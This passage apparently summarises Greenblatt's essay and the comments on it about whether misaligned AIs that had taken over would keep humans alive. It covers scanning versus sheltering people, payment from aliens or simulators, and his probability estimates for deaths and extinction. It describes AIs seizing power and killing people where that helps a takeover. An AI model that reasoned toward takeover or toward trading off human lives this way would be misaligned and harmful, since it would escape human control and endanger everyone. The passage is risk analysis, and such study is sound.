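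A commenter argued that stored scans would also attract more buyers. When the AI decides, it won't know who is out there or what they want. With the scans, it could rebuild the people and even the solar system later, so it would lose only those buyers who insisted on the originals. Some aliens might prefer an untouched copy from the time of the takeover to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might just be curious, and competition among buyers could raise the price.

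Greenblatt doubts that scanning people instead of sheltering them would save the AI much. It would have to gather people together in either case, and the delay from doing so accounts for most of its loss. Once people were in shelters, even giving them a whole star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. He also expects that anyone offering the AI resources on humans' behalf would mostly want to give humans what they want, and many people would regard a forced upload as death. He would find it surprising if whoever offered the most wanted something nearly as bad for humans as being killed.

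His point about delay is persuasive. By scanning people instead of keeping them alive, the AI would save less than a billionth of its resources. If 1 percent of its resources depended on the choice, a one in ten million greater chance that buyers wanted living people would justify keeping them alive. If the AI could scan people without harming them, it could have the scans and keep the people alive too. His view of the buyers is more speculative, since nobody knows what aliens would want with humans. Observers who were content with scans would give the AI no reason to leave humans their property.

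### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people alive and carry a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because someone would pay them. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20 percent, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. This leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is sufficient.

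After some adjustments, including one for AIs that care about humans much more, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds 5 percent for the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AIs gain or keep power, and 4 percent for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

The very small values of *c* apply only to industrial expansion. A motive worth a billionth of an AI's resources would not stop it from killing billions of people if that raised its chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point.

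Greenblatt calls the essay low-effort and has revised his numbers several times. In 2023 he gave a one in three chance that AIs would kill every human after a takeover, and he later lowered his estimates. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 to 35 percent. He gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that others would offer them enough to keep humans alive, provided that the AIs cared about such offers and nobody offered more for something else.

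Only part of his optimism comes from outsiders. When another commenter asked how the AIs' motive for keeping people alive divided between trade and their own kindness, he suggested 60 percent trade and 40 percent kindness but said he didn't know. By trade he means that aliens, simulators or distant agents might give the AIs something in return for keeping people alive, without caring whether the AIs had broken a promise. All his estimates assume that the AIs have already taken power. He counts people as survivors even if they own nothing and live in shelters, or as computer copies if they would accept that on reflection.
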